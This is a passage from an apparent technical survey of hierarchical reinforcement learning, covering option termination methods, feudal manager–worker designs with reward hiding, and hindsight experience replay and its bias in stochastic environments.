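Harutyunyan and colleagues found the deliberation cost highly sensitive to $\eta$. In their tests, options trained with it tended to terminate in every state or in none. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) accepts that the margin controls how long options last, but argues that an agent with only one level of options is poorly suited to tasks with several very different timescales. Its method learns options that call other options.

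The termination critic, which Harutyunyan and colleagues propose, takes the task reward out of the ending rule altogether. An option's policy still learns from task reward, but its ending probabilities learn to make the final state predictable. The measure is entropy, which is lowest when the option always ends in the same state:

$$H(X_f \mid o) = -\sum_{x} P(x \mid o)\log P(x \mid o)$$

Here $P(x \mid o)$ is the probability that option $o$ ends in state $x$. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0. One that is equally likely to end in either of two doorways has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is equally likely to end in any of the grid's 104 cells has an entropy of 6.7 bits.

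The agent learns a model of where each option ends, much as it would learn a value function. Suppose an option ends at a doorway 60% of the time and in a particular corridor cell 5% of the time. If it passes through the doorway and ends in the corridor cell, the main term in the update raises the probability that the option ends when it reaches the doorway. A second term corrects for where the option started.

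Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination critic with the deliberation-cost agent in the four-room grid, where the goal moved to one of eight places every 20 episodes. The upper policy's values took the goal into account, but the options could not observe it. Averaged over a range of settings, the termination critic performed better throughout training, and its options ended in small, distinct regions. The researchers also ran a planner for ten rounds with various sets of four options. It generally did better with options whose endings were more predictable, and options from the deliberation-cost agent gave it little advantage over single moves.

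A predictable ending isn't necessarily useful, since an option that always stops in a useless corner has the same entropy as one that always stops in a doorway. Harutyunyan and colleagues find that learning favours the states an option visits most, which helps only if the option's policy already goes somewhere worthwhile. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) aims for diversity among the options instead of predictability.

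By the third test, the termination critic's ending rule is decoupled, although the option's values are not. The rule does not respond when a better option appears partway through, however much better it is, so an agent that needs to respond would also have to use interruption.

### Do learned endings help at all?

Liu and Jing, who also measured execution loss, studied how option-critic ends its options in *When Do Options Help?* (2026). They trained option-critic in the four-room grid with a reward of −1 for each move, and compared it with a copy that had to end its option at every step. They then computed the expected number of steps to the goal exactly from the trained policies.

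| Options | Learned endings | Forced to end every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

The differences are within the noise, so the gain from adding options doesn't depend on options lasting longer than a step. With the original reward of 1 at the goal, learned termination reduced the number of steps measured during training by 12% to 24% with two options, but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

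Liu and Jing attribute the gain to a different fault, which is that the policies inside the options barely explored. In about three fifths of states, a typical option had settled on a wrong action, and adding options made it less likely that all of them were wrong in the same state. When Liu and Jing added some random actions during the second half of training, the average for a single option under the original reward fell from 307 steps to 55, and all 350 training runs improved.

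An ending rule based on value can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 0.5. With probability 1/16, the agent's first two tries of the good option both give 0, so its estimate for that option is 0. The upper policy would choose the good option again because it has little data on it, but the ending rule compares 0.5 with 0 and keeps the bad option running forever. A deliberation cost would make this worse, since the good option's estimate would have to exceed the bad one's by a margin.

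Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps because both hold down the termination probability without removing the reason it rises. They leave open whether either method can be proved to help. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) still treats the collapse of options to single steps as a problem to solve, and proposes an adaptive switching cost to address it.

Liu and Jing's criticism concerns the number of steps to the goal, whereas Harb and colleagues justified the deliberation cost by the computation it saves. An agent that reaches the goal in the same number of steps with fewer decisions would show no gain in Liu and Jing's table. Klissarov and colleagues treat computation as a third quantity to trade off against performance and the amount of data, and ask whether the benefits of a learned hierarchy justify the resources needed to find it.

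### Inertia or a taste for the subgoal

An agent trained with a deliberation cost may look as if it values the state it is heading for. The control run from the persistence test can distinguish it from an agent that does value that state. Suppose option A is worth 9.8 in task reward and option B is worth 10.0. One agent has a margin of 0.5 with $\tau = 0$. Another has no margin, but its values include a pseudo-reward of 0.5 for reaching A's ending state.

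| Agent | Already running A | No option running |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 0.5 for ending | continues with A | chooses B |
| Pseudo-reward of 0.5 at A's ending | continues with A | chooses A |

The first agent tends to continue the option it is already following. The deliberation cost is the same for every option and does not depend on where the option leads, so it gives the agent no reason to start A or to return to A after an interruption. With $\tau = \gamma$, the first agent might start A, but only if A leads to fewer later decisions.

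Making fewer decisions saved little computation in the Atari experiments, because the agent's network computed the termination probabilities and option values from the same features. Harb and colleagues chose the range of $\eta$ to suit the scale of the values in the games, and they also interpret the margin as an allowance for errors in the value estimates. The deliberation cost would measure a real saving in computation for an agent that had to run a long simulation before each choice.

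Setting the cost to zero after training has different effects depending on how the agent ends its options. These follow from the update rules:

- If the agent has stopped learning, nothing changes. The cost appears only in the update, and the trained ending probabilities already contain its effect.
- If the agent keeps learning, its ending probabilities start to rise wherever another option looks better. The change is slow where the agent is most committed, because the slope of a sigmoid is $\beta(1-\beta)$. At an ending probability of 0.01 the slope is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than at 0.5.
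- If the agent compares values at every step and uses the cost as an explicit margin, the persistence stops at once when $\tau = 0$. With $\tau = \gamma$, the values still contain the old charges until the agent relearns them.

The same distinction matters when the value gap exceeds the margin. Training raises the ending probability in such states, so a trained agent will usually leave its option in situations like those it trained on. Suppose a shortcut opens after training, making another option worth 15 while the current one is still worth 9.8. The gap is 5.2, ten times the margin, but a frozen agent whose ending probabilities don't respond to the shortcut will continue its option to the usual ending. An agent with an explicit margin would leave at the first step if its values were up to date.

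Bacon and colleagues moved the goal in the four-room grid after 1,000 episodes, while the agents were still learning. Across 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two agents without options.

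## Workers that never see the task's reward

In option-critic, every part of the agent learns from the task reward. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, reward hiding means that only the top manager does. Dayan and Hinton add a second rule, information hiding, to keep the levels separate.

### Who gets paid

Suppose a manager's own order is to bring the agent to the kitchen, and it tells its worker to go through the left-hand door. Reward hiding separates the two payments:

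| Worker went through the left-hand door | Agent reached the kitchen | Worker's reward | Manager's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

The rule in the second row lets the lower levels learn before the higher ones. A worker can learn to go through doors while its manager is still choosing the wrong ones, even if the agent has never completed the task. The rule in the third row gives the worker a reason to follow the manager's instructions. If the worker earned reward whenever the agent reached the kitchen, it would learn the way there and could ignore which door the manager chose.

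Information hiding limits what each level knows. A worker doesn't know what order its manager received, and the manager doesn't know how the worker carried out the order it was given. The manager sees the state only in the detail it needs to make its own choices. It also needs to know whether the worker met the order and at what cost.

Dayan and Hinton accept that hiding higher-level orders from workers wastes some opportunities. A worker that knew what its manager had been ordered to do could sometimes bypass the manager and do better. But if every worker knew all the orders above it, each would face a problem as large as the whole task.

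### Orders in a maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on finding a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each region. A manager could order the one below to move to the neighbouring region to the north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the present region. The top manager's own order was always to search the whole maze. At the bottom only the four moves were available, because there is nothing to search inside a single square.

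In an 8 by 8 maze with a barrier, the orders at one moment might be:

| Manager of | Its own order | What it sees | What it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole maze | Search here | Which quarter the agent is in | Go south |
| That quarter | Go south | Which block the agent is in | Go east |
| That block | Go east | Which square the agent is in | Move north |

Each manager keeps a table of Q values for the orders it can give, with the order it has received as part of the state. The 8 by 8 maze requires about 1,700 values, compared with 256 for ordinary Q-learning, because every manager has to learn to satisfy every order, including those the current task never needs. Dayan and Hinton call this very inefficient for some tasks and expect the design to be more useful where the orders change.

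By design, a manager regains control only when the agent enters a different region at that manager's level. If the manager of the whole maze orders a move south, it can't withdraw the order until the agent leaves its current quarter of the maze.

Managers learn only from orders that the levels below obeyed. If the top manager orders a move south and the agent goes west, the system doesn't update the value of "go south". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains the problem this rule addresses. Any reinforcement learner has to work out which step caused a reward, but a hierarchical one also has to work out whether a bad result came from a poor order or from a worker that failed to follow it. Dayan and Hinton's rule discards the results of orders that weren't followed, and so throws away much of the early experience.

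### Moving the goal

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. Many early moves taught the managers nothing, and the system had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster, because a high-level order could send the agent straight to another part of the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method and advise caution in interpreting the results. Trials on mazes of other sizes suggested that the feudal system overtakes Q-learning sooner as mazes get more complex.

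After the goal was moved, the workers kept their skills, including moves between regions that the agent had never needed to find the first goal. The system could use these skills to explore efficiently, but only after it had slowly learned to stop searching in the old place.

The slowness after the goal moved comes from the order to search. The value of "go east" depends on the length of the path to the next region, which doesn't change when the goal moves. "Search here" succeeds only when the agent finds the goal, so its value depends on where the goal is. After the move, the managers had outdated values for searching the old region. A copy of the agent with no order under way would also have gone there, so the problem was the cached values, which more experience could correct.

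A second fault came from the way the maze was divided. In one square the trained system moved north although south was better. The top manager sees only which quarter the agent is in, so it must choose its orders the same way for every square in that quarter. For example, a quarter might have exits to the north and south, with the north route shorter from twelve of its sixteen squares. A manager that learns the average value of each order will tend to order north from the other four squares as well, and the workers will carry out the order efficiently.

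Dayan and Hinton worry more that the higher levels can't see some of the details that affect what happens next, which can make some tasks impossible for those levels to solve.

### Orders as directions

Dayan and Hinton drew the regions by hand, but *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) introduced FuN, a neural network that learns which goals to set. Its manager turns the screen image into a list of numbers $s_t$, the latent state, and outputs a goal $g_t$, a direction in the space of those numbers. The worker chooses an action at every step. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably move the latent state in a given direction than bring it to an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be a sensible goal in many states, as swimming up for air is in a submarine game.

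The worker's pseudo-reward measures how well the recent changes of state match the recent orders:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 10 steps. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the order is $(1,0)$ and the state changes by $(3,4)$. The cosine is then $3/5 = 0.6$. A change of $(5,0)$ would give 1.

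The manager learns from the task reward by a different rule:

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos\left(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the manager's adjustable weights, and $A^M_t$ is the task return minus the return the manager expected. If the stretch with the change $(3,4)$ went better than expected, the update turns the next such order from $(1,0)$ towards $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction the agent actually took. If it went worse, the update turns the order away from that direction. FuN's manager therefore learns even when the worker disobeys, unlike a manager in Dayan and Hinton's maze. The update is a correct policy gradient only if the agent's actual directions cluster around the ordered ones in a particular way, and the worker's pseudo-reward encourages this clustering.

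No gradient passes from the worker's actions back to the manager. Training the whole network end to end would have turned the goals into internal numbers with no meaning as directions, and when Vezhnevets and colleagues tried it without a pseudo-reward, the scores were much lower. The worker can't ignore the manager, because the network multiplies the worker's preferences among actions by a summary of the manager's recent goals, and that summary has no constant term.

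That summary is the sum of the manager's latest eleven orders, so it changes direction with a short delay. If the manager completely reverses its direction, the sum keeps pointing the old way for five steps and reverses on the sixth.

### The task reward in FuN's worker

Reward hiding would have FuN's worker learn from the pseudo-reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose what they call a softer approach, and trained the worker to maximise

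$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t$$

where $R_t$ is the task return, $R^I_t$ is the return in pseudo-reward and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The worker's values therefore contain task reward, and by the third test they are not decoupled.

The weight determines when the worker leaves the ordered direction. Suppose one path follows that direction and earns a pseudo-reward return of 2 and no task reward. Another leaves it to collect a coin, earning a pseudo-reward return of 0.5 and a task return of 1.

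| What the worker maximises | Following the order | Collecting the coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reward only | 2 | 0.5 | follow |
| Both, $\alpha = 1$ | 2 | 1.5 | follow |
| Both, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.25 | coin |
| Task reward only, $\alpha = 0$ | 0 | 1 | coin |

Vezhnevets and colleagues trained agents with many values of $\alpha$ and compared their scores. In the Atari games Gravitar and Amidar, higher values of $\alpha$ clearly went with higher scores. In other games, the best value could be below 1. These runs don't test reward hiding, because the task reward always keeps its full weight.

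A separate experiment trained a purely feudal version of the agent, whose worker received only the pseudo-reward. This version scored better than the other altered versions but worse than the full design. Giving the worker some task reward helped, but the agent could still learn without it.

The full FuN design did best where reward comes late. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, it solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat network with memory needed over 300 million steps to solve the same room, then stalled until about 900 million. FuN also learned faster and scored higher on four memory tasks in a 3D world, but the flat network did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. The Atari curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, so they reflect well-tuned agents more than typical ones.

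In Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the manager's goals and gave the worker one of them for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen. This is the first half of a misdirection test, since it overrides the manager and shows that the worker follows the substituted goal. They reported where the submarine went but not how well it scored, so we don't know how much a bad goal lowers the score.

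### A worker paid only for goals

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* that when a hierarchy's lower level needs task reward, the upper level's contribution is in doubt. They write that FuN showed no clear benefit over the flat network. This is fair for the Atari games taken together, but it leaves out the memory tasks, where FuN was ahead throughout.

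The Director agent gives its worker no task reward. It learns a model of the environment, and its manager picks a goal state in that model every 8 steps. The manager maximises task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The worker earns reward for matching the goal.

Director was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that sees a maze through its own camera and receives reward only while touching the goal object, in episodes of up to 3,000 steps. Director learned to reach the goal in all four mazes. DreamerV2, a flat agent built on the same kind of model, succeeded only in the smallest. Director's exploration bonus might explain some of the difference, but a flat agent with its own exploration bonus also failed in the larger mazes, partly because the robot kept flipping over.

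Hafner and colleagues tested two versions of their agent on standard tasks. In the first, the worker was rewarded only for reaching goals. In the second, it also received task reward at half weight. The first version learned successfully on a wide range of tasks but performed worse than DreamerV2 on some of them, while the second matched DreamerV2. The researchers suggest that a manager's goals can be too coarse to convey the details a task needs, and that task reward lets the worker fill them in.

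Director's manager chooses a goal at fixed intervals of 8 steps, so an outdated goal lasts at most 8 steps unless the manager chooses it again. The fixed interval can also be a drawback when the worker reaches its goal early, so Hafner and colleagues suggest letting the manager choose again as soon as that happens.

### Managers and workers as separate agents

The parts of a feudal hierarchy can also be separate agents that act at the same time. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), only the top manager receives the task reward. The manager sends each worker a message, and a fixed rule turns the message into the worker's reward.

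A small game shows why this can help. Two players each choose A or B, and the team scores 1 if they choose differently. Both (A, B) and (B, A) are good outcomes, and without a way to agree the players may miss them. Suppose the first player becomes the manager and announces that it wants the second to play A. The payoffs, with the manager's first, become:

| | Worker plays A | Worker plays B |
|---|---|---|
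| **Manager plays A** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Manager plays B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The four cells show the four cases of reward hiding. The worker earns more by playing A whatever the manager does, so the manager can safely play B, and the team scores.

Ahilan and Dayan's main experiments use a task with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees which of several coloured landmarks is the target but can't move, while the listener can move but doesn't know the target. In the usual version, both receive a penalty equal to the listener's distance from the target. They made the speaker the manager and instead rewarded the listener for being near whichever landmark the speaker named.

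They compared this with two methods that share the task reward among all agents. DDPG trains each agent alone, while MADDPG gives each agent access to the others' observations and actions during training. The table gives the average reward per episode after 100,000 episodes, and values closer to zero are better. The last column is a listener that always goes to the middle of the landmarks.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Middle |
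|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and few landmarks, MADDPG performed as well as the feudal agents or slightly better. When there were more listeners or landmarks, the feudal agents' performance dropped only a little, while the other methods did about as well as simply going to the middle.

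The advantage comes from the order in which the agents learn. For the first 10,000 episodes only the listener learned, while the untrained speaker named landmarks more or less at random. With twelve landmarks, the speaker named the true target about one time in twelve, so a listener trained on the task's reward would learn little from its messages. The feudal listener learned to go wherever the speaker sent it. The speaker then only had to learn which landmark to name, and it eventually named the right one every time.

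Ahilan and Dayan also made the speaker repeat each message for 8 steps in episodes of 25 steps. Without repeats, the feudal agents did about as well as MADDPG, and a single repeat improved them greatly. As in Liu and Jing's grid, holding a subgoal fixed helps a learner that otherwise could not practise it long enough to reach it.

In a second task, three listeners had to cover three targets among six landmarks without colliding. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team and collided less than a quarter as often. Reward hiding was incomplete because the listeners, but not the manager, were penalized for their own collisions. Ahilan and Dayan note that a fuller treatment could draw on economists' work on paying someone whose aims differ from your own. They also chose the hierarchy and the possible messages by hand, so the results apply to tasks where someone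 already knows a good set of subgoals.

### Which part has the goal?

A worker that receives no task reward is decoupled from the task, because its values don't respond to that reward. If caring about the task means having values that do, the worker can't care about it.

That leaves open what the manager and worker do together. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, study the question for an actor-critic agent, which also has two parts. The critic's objective is to predict the reward of each action accurately, and the actor's is to pick the action with the highest prediction. Neither objective is the reward itself. Suppose actions A and B give rewards of 3 and 5. An accurate critic predicts these values, and the actor picks B. If A's reward rises to 8, the critic relearns its prediction and the actor switches to A. Someone who treated the pair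 as one agent maximising reward would have predicted both choices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step task, a model with a single agent maximising the true reward is a valid summary of a more detailed model with an actor and a critic. A summary is valid if both models give the same results after every intervention that the simpler one can describe. *Discovering Agents* (2022) had modelled the actor and critic as separate agents with different aims, and included the single-agent model as a coarser view.

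The test can also be applied to a speaker and listener with two landmarks. In each row, every part that the experimenter doesn't hold fixed has had time to relearn.

| Situation | Speaker's order | Listener goes to | One agent seeking the task reward would go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward at red | red | red | red |
| Task reward moves to blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Task reward at blue, and the order "red" now pays for blue | red | blue | blue |
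| Task reward at blue, but the experimenter fixes the order at "red" | red | red | blue |

The single-agent model is right in the first three rows. In the third, changing the worker's reward doesn't change where the worker ends up, because the speaker learns to send the other message. The model fails in the last row, where the experimenter has taken over the part that connects the pair to the task. The actor-critic proof has the same limit, because its single-agent model leaves out the critic and so can't describe an intervention on it.

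So the hierarchy as a whole can still optimize the task reward when the worker doesn't, as long as the manager is accurate and still learning. If the manager chooses a bad subgoal, a worker trained without the task reward will still follow it, because its values don't reflect the harm to the task. FuN's worker also receives the task reward, so it can deviate from a bad subgoal, as the table with the coin showed, but the same reward would also lead it to abandon a good subgoal for a nearby coin.

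The answer also depends on whether the parts are still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes when something else in the system changes. They prove that, under a technical condition, parts whose policies are all fixed can't form a non-trivial higher-level agent. A manager and worker with fixed policies still react to what they observe, but moving the reward would no longer change those policies.

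Two other works put more weight on the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices such as where its boundary lies and what counts as pursuing a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) allows that one system may fit several descriptions as an agent. The last row of the table is still a question of fact, whatever the observer chooses. To predict what the pair will do under a bad order, one should model the worker separately, and one should do the same for a language model trained only on a supervisor's approval.

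Jørgensen and colleagues also show that the rule joining the parts can matter as much as the parts. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each with their own preferences about pollution, and tried to predict each country's choice by treating it as a single agent. Under a voting rule that makes people pay for their influence, the single-agent model had 95.0% less error than always predicting the original outcome. Under median voting, it had 88.6% less. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it did 9.3% worse than this baseline.

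The task can still influence a worker that never sees its reward, by affecting which goals the worker practises. In a design like Director's, the worker trains on goals set by the manager, which favours those that earn task reward. The worker may therefore be better at subgoals that served the old task than at those a new task needs, even though its values contain no task reward. The feudal listener avoided this at first because the early orders it received were nearly random.

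### Blind workers in 2025 and 2026

Designers still build workers that learn without any task reward. *DHP* (2025) plans over discrete subgoals and rewards its worker only for how closely the worker's states match the goal it was given. *RMTL* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that picks up objects in three phases (approach, align and grasp). A model that compares images with text scores each phase, and the worker's only reward is the score for the current phase. A manager chooses a phase every three steps and learns from the returns that follow. When the manager starts learning, the worker's policy is frozen for 50,000 steps so that the manager's learning target doesn't keep changing.

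Other methods give the worker some task reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) assigns orders to drones or ground couriers. Its worker gains reward for using the manager's preferred vehicle type and loses reward for using the other, but it also receives a shared reward so that it "cares about the final result". *HERAKLES* (2025), which uses FuN as a comparison method, gives its worker both the task reward and a pseudo-reward, with a weight of 0.5 on the pseudo-reward.

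*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties each worker's reward to the task without giving it the task reward itself. Each worker receives the advantage of the manager above it, which measures how much better the manager's outcome was than expected. The paper proves that when every worker maximises this reward, the team maximises its shared objective. The method gives up reward hiding, because workers are no longer rewarded for following bad orders. The three-level version applies only to cooperative problems.

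Some methods keep the division of labour but drop the worker's reward. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the lower level learns by imitating behaviour labelled with its goal, and only the choice of goals uses reinforcement learning. The lower units in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (2026) don't observe their own payoff, and a parent passes its child only a single bit of evaluation.

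Klissarov and colleagues point out that all feudal methods share a weakness to some degree: if the task reward is so sparse that the manager learns little, its goals may teach the worker little. Dayan and Hinton, by contrast, expected workers to become competent before the top level had succeeded at all. Their managers had only five orders to choose from, and Ahilan and Dayan's speaker had at most twelve, so even random orders gave a worker practice at all of them. Director's worker goals are points in a thousand-dimensional space, which a manager couldn't cover by choosing points at random. Director therefore restricts its manager to a compact set of codes and rewards it for exploring, while methods that relabel past attempts also let the worker learn from failures.

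*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes FuN as a model of delegation because its manager learns which subgoals lead to reward without mastering the actions that reach them. A transfer experiment supports this. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FuN on Atari games with each chosen action repeated four times, then moved it to a version without repeats and lengthened the manager's timescale to match. The transferred agent beat both FuN and the flat network trained from scratch, and it gained from transfer in every game they tried.

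How long a manager's order should stay in force is still an open design question. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) examines it in a small two-level network with FuN-style directions. Each order lasts until the manager intervenes again, so an experimenter can vary when the manager revises it while holding everything else fixed.

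## Values for reaching any goal, and hindsight relabelling

In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling proposed an agent that keeps a table of values for each goal and updates every table after every move, so it learns about all its goals at once.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Kaelbling to the present. It gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that happens to pass the dentist and a road leading to the gym. The walk is also a successful trip to the dentist, and it gives useful information about getting to the gym.

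In symbols, a move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ changes one entry for every goal $g$:

$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,g) + \alpha\left[r_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)\right]$$

Here $r_g(s')$ is a pseudo-reward, 1 if $s'$ meets goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. When $s'$ meets the goal, the attempt ends and the last term is omitted. Suppose an agent in the chain of hall, landing and room sets out for the room but turns back at the landing. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and every entry starting at 0, the table for the room doesn't change, but in the table for the landing, the value of walking forward from the hall rises to 0.5.

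These tables quickly become large. If every one of the taxi's 25 squares were a goal, the tables would hold 2,500 values for the four moves, compared with the 400 that Navigate needed for its four targets. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value function approximators, neural networks that take both the state and the goal as inputs. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes, each training episode begins with a start state and a goal that stays fixed until the episode ends, and the network learns by the same kind of update as Q-learning. One network can then estimate values for goals it has rarely or never practised by generalising from similar ones.

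Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that this is ordinary Q-learning in an environment whose state includes the goal. It therefore learns nothing until the agent reaches a goal it was aiming at. If the agent has to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a goal in $n$ dimensions, the probability that a noisy attempt succeeds shrinks like $\varepsilon^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is on the order of one in a hundred in two dimensions and one in a million in six. In their test, the method no longer learned in six dimensions.

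### Learning from the goal the agent did reach

Andrychowicz and colleagues got round this by letting the agent learn from its failures. They compare it to a hockey player whose shot goes wide on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it still teaches the player something about shooting. Their method, hindsight experience replay or HER, works like this:

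1. The agent draws a start state and a goal $g$, and acts towards $g$ until the episode ends.
2. It stores every move together with $g$ and the reward for $g$, which is 0 if the move reaches the goal and −1 otherwise.
3. It picks one or more extra goals from the states it actually reached. The simplest choice is the final state.
4. For each extra goal $g'$, it stores every move again, with $g'$ as the goal and the rewards recalculated for $g'$.
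5. It trains the network on random batches of stored moves. The learning method has to be off-policy, meaning that, like Q-learning, it can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose.

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify step 4 by noting that the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. The designer also needs a way to calculate the reward for any goal and to find a goal that a given state satisfies.

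"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested its method on a string of bits in which each action flips one bit. In the following episode with three bits, the agent starts at 000 and aims for 111.

| Move | New state | Reward for the goal 111 | Reward for the goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first bit | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the second bit | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the first bit | 010 | −1 | 0 |

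The original goal gives the same reward for every move, so the agent can't tell good moves from bad ones, but the relabelled copy contains a success. In 2017, an ordinary deep Q-network could solve the puzzle with up to 13 bits (8,192 possible states). With HER, the same network solved it with 50 bits (about a million billion states).

Andrychowicz and colleagues then simulated a robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was near its target. DDPG, a method for learning continuous movements, solved none of the tasks alone, and adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly, although the lifting agent began half its training episodes with the box already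 in the gripper, which made learning easier.

The best extra goals were $k$ states from later in the same episode, with $k$ equal to 4 or 8, and only this choice nearly solved sliding. Larger $k$ made performance worse because it left too few records with the original goals in the memory. HER also helped when the agent had just one goal, and agents learned faster when they trained on many goals, so training on many goals can help even when only one matters.

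The lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on a physical robot. After Andrychowicz and colleagues retrained it with random errors in its observations, it succeeded in all 5.

### Counting the lucky attempts several times

The goal doesn't affect how the environment responds, but in step 3 the agent picks the new goal after seeing the response. If chance affects the outcome, this distorts the agent's estimates. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias in *USHER*. When a random event stops the agent from reaching a state, HER never picks that state as the new goal, so it doesn't record the failure.

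Suppose an agent wants to cross a ravine. It can jump, which gets it to the far side 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it at the bottom. It can also take a bridge, which always gets it across in 12 steps. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. The agent jumps 100 times with the far side as its goal and stores four relabelled copies of each jump.

| Outcome | Jumps | Original records for the far side | Relabelled records for the far side | Successes among them |
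|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands on the far side | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Falls | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 |

The 360 relabelled copies of the failed jumps have the bottom of the ravine as their goal, so they don't count as failures to reach the far side. For the far side, the agent has 50 successes in 140 records, so it estimates the chance of success as 0.36, when the true chance is 0.10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bridge is worth $0.9^{12}$, about 0.28. The jump takes one step, so the agent values it at $0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.32$ and chooses it over the bridge, though it is really worth 0.09. Further jumps would not correct the mistake, because they add successes and failures in the same proportions.

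If the true chance is $p$ and the agent stores $k$ relabelled copies, the estimated chance is

$$\frac{p(1+k)}{1+kp}$$

| Relabelled copies, $k$ | Estimated chance | Estimated value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | bridge |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | bridge |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | jump |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | jump |

The settings that worked best for the robot arm, 4 and 8, both give the wrong answer here. Jumps that the agent makes while pursuing another goal increase the error, because they add records for the far side only when they succeed. Another 100 such jumps would add 40 successes and no failures, raising the estimate with four copies to 90 out of 180.

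Blier and Ollivier prove that HER can fail in this way in any finite environment if we add one action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their tests the agent learned to choose it every time. Suppose there are 100 states, the agent draws its goals evenly, and it takes this action 10,000 times, storing the original record and four relabelled copies each time. For any one goal, it has 100 original records with about 1 success, and 400 relabelled records that are all successes. It therefore estimates the action's chance of reaching the goal as 0.80, when the true chance is 0.01.

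They also prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every state. An action in a given state then always has the same outcome, so there are no unlucky cases to leave out. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which helps explain why HER works so well on them.

The count for the ravine assumes that relabelled copies have exactly the same goal as the original. This almost never happens if goals are points in a continuous space. Schramm and colleagues prove that in this case, a version of HER that keeps the agent's goal separate from the relabelled one gives the network a correct learning target for the agent's goal. But a network's estimate for one goal also depends on what it has learned about nearby goals, so the bias can still affect its estimates.

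### Corrections and what they gained

Researchers had tried to correct the bias before *USHER*. *ARCHER* (2018) gives relabelled records a different weight from original ones. Blier and Ollivier avoid relabelling by calculating the effect of an infinitely precise reward directly. This removes the bias, but their estimates vary more than HER's and learning is less efficient in deterministic environments. Schramm and colleagues argue that the derivation of another correction, bias-corrected HER, wrongly assumes that the next state doesn't depend on the relabelled goal.

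The correction in *USHER* gives each record a weight that cancels the overcounting. For the ravine, the calculation is:

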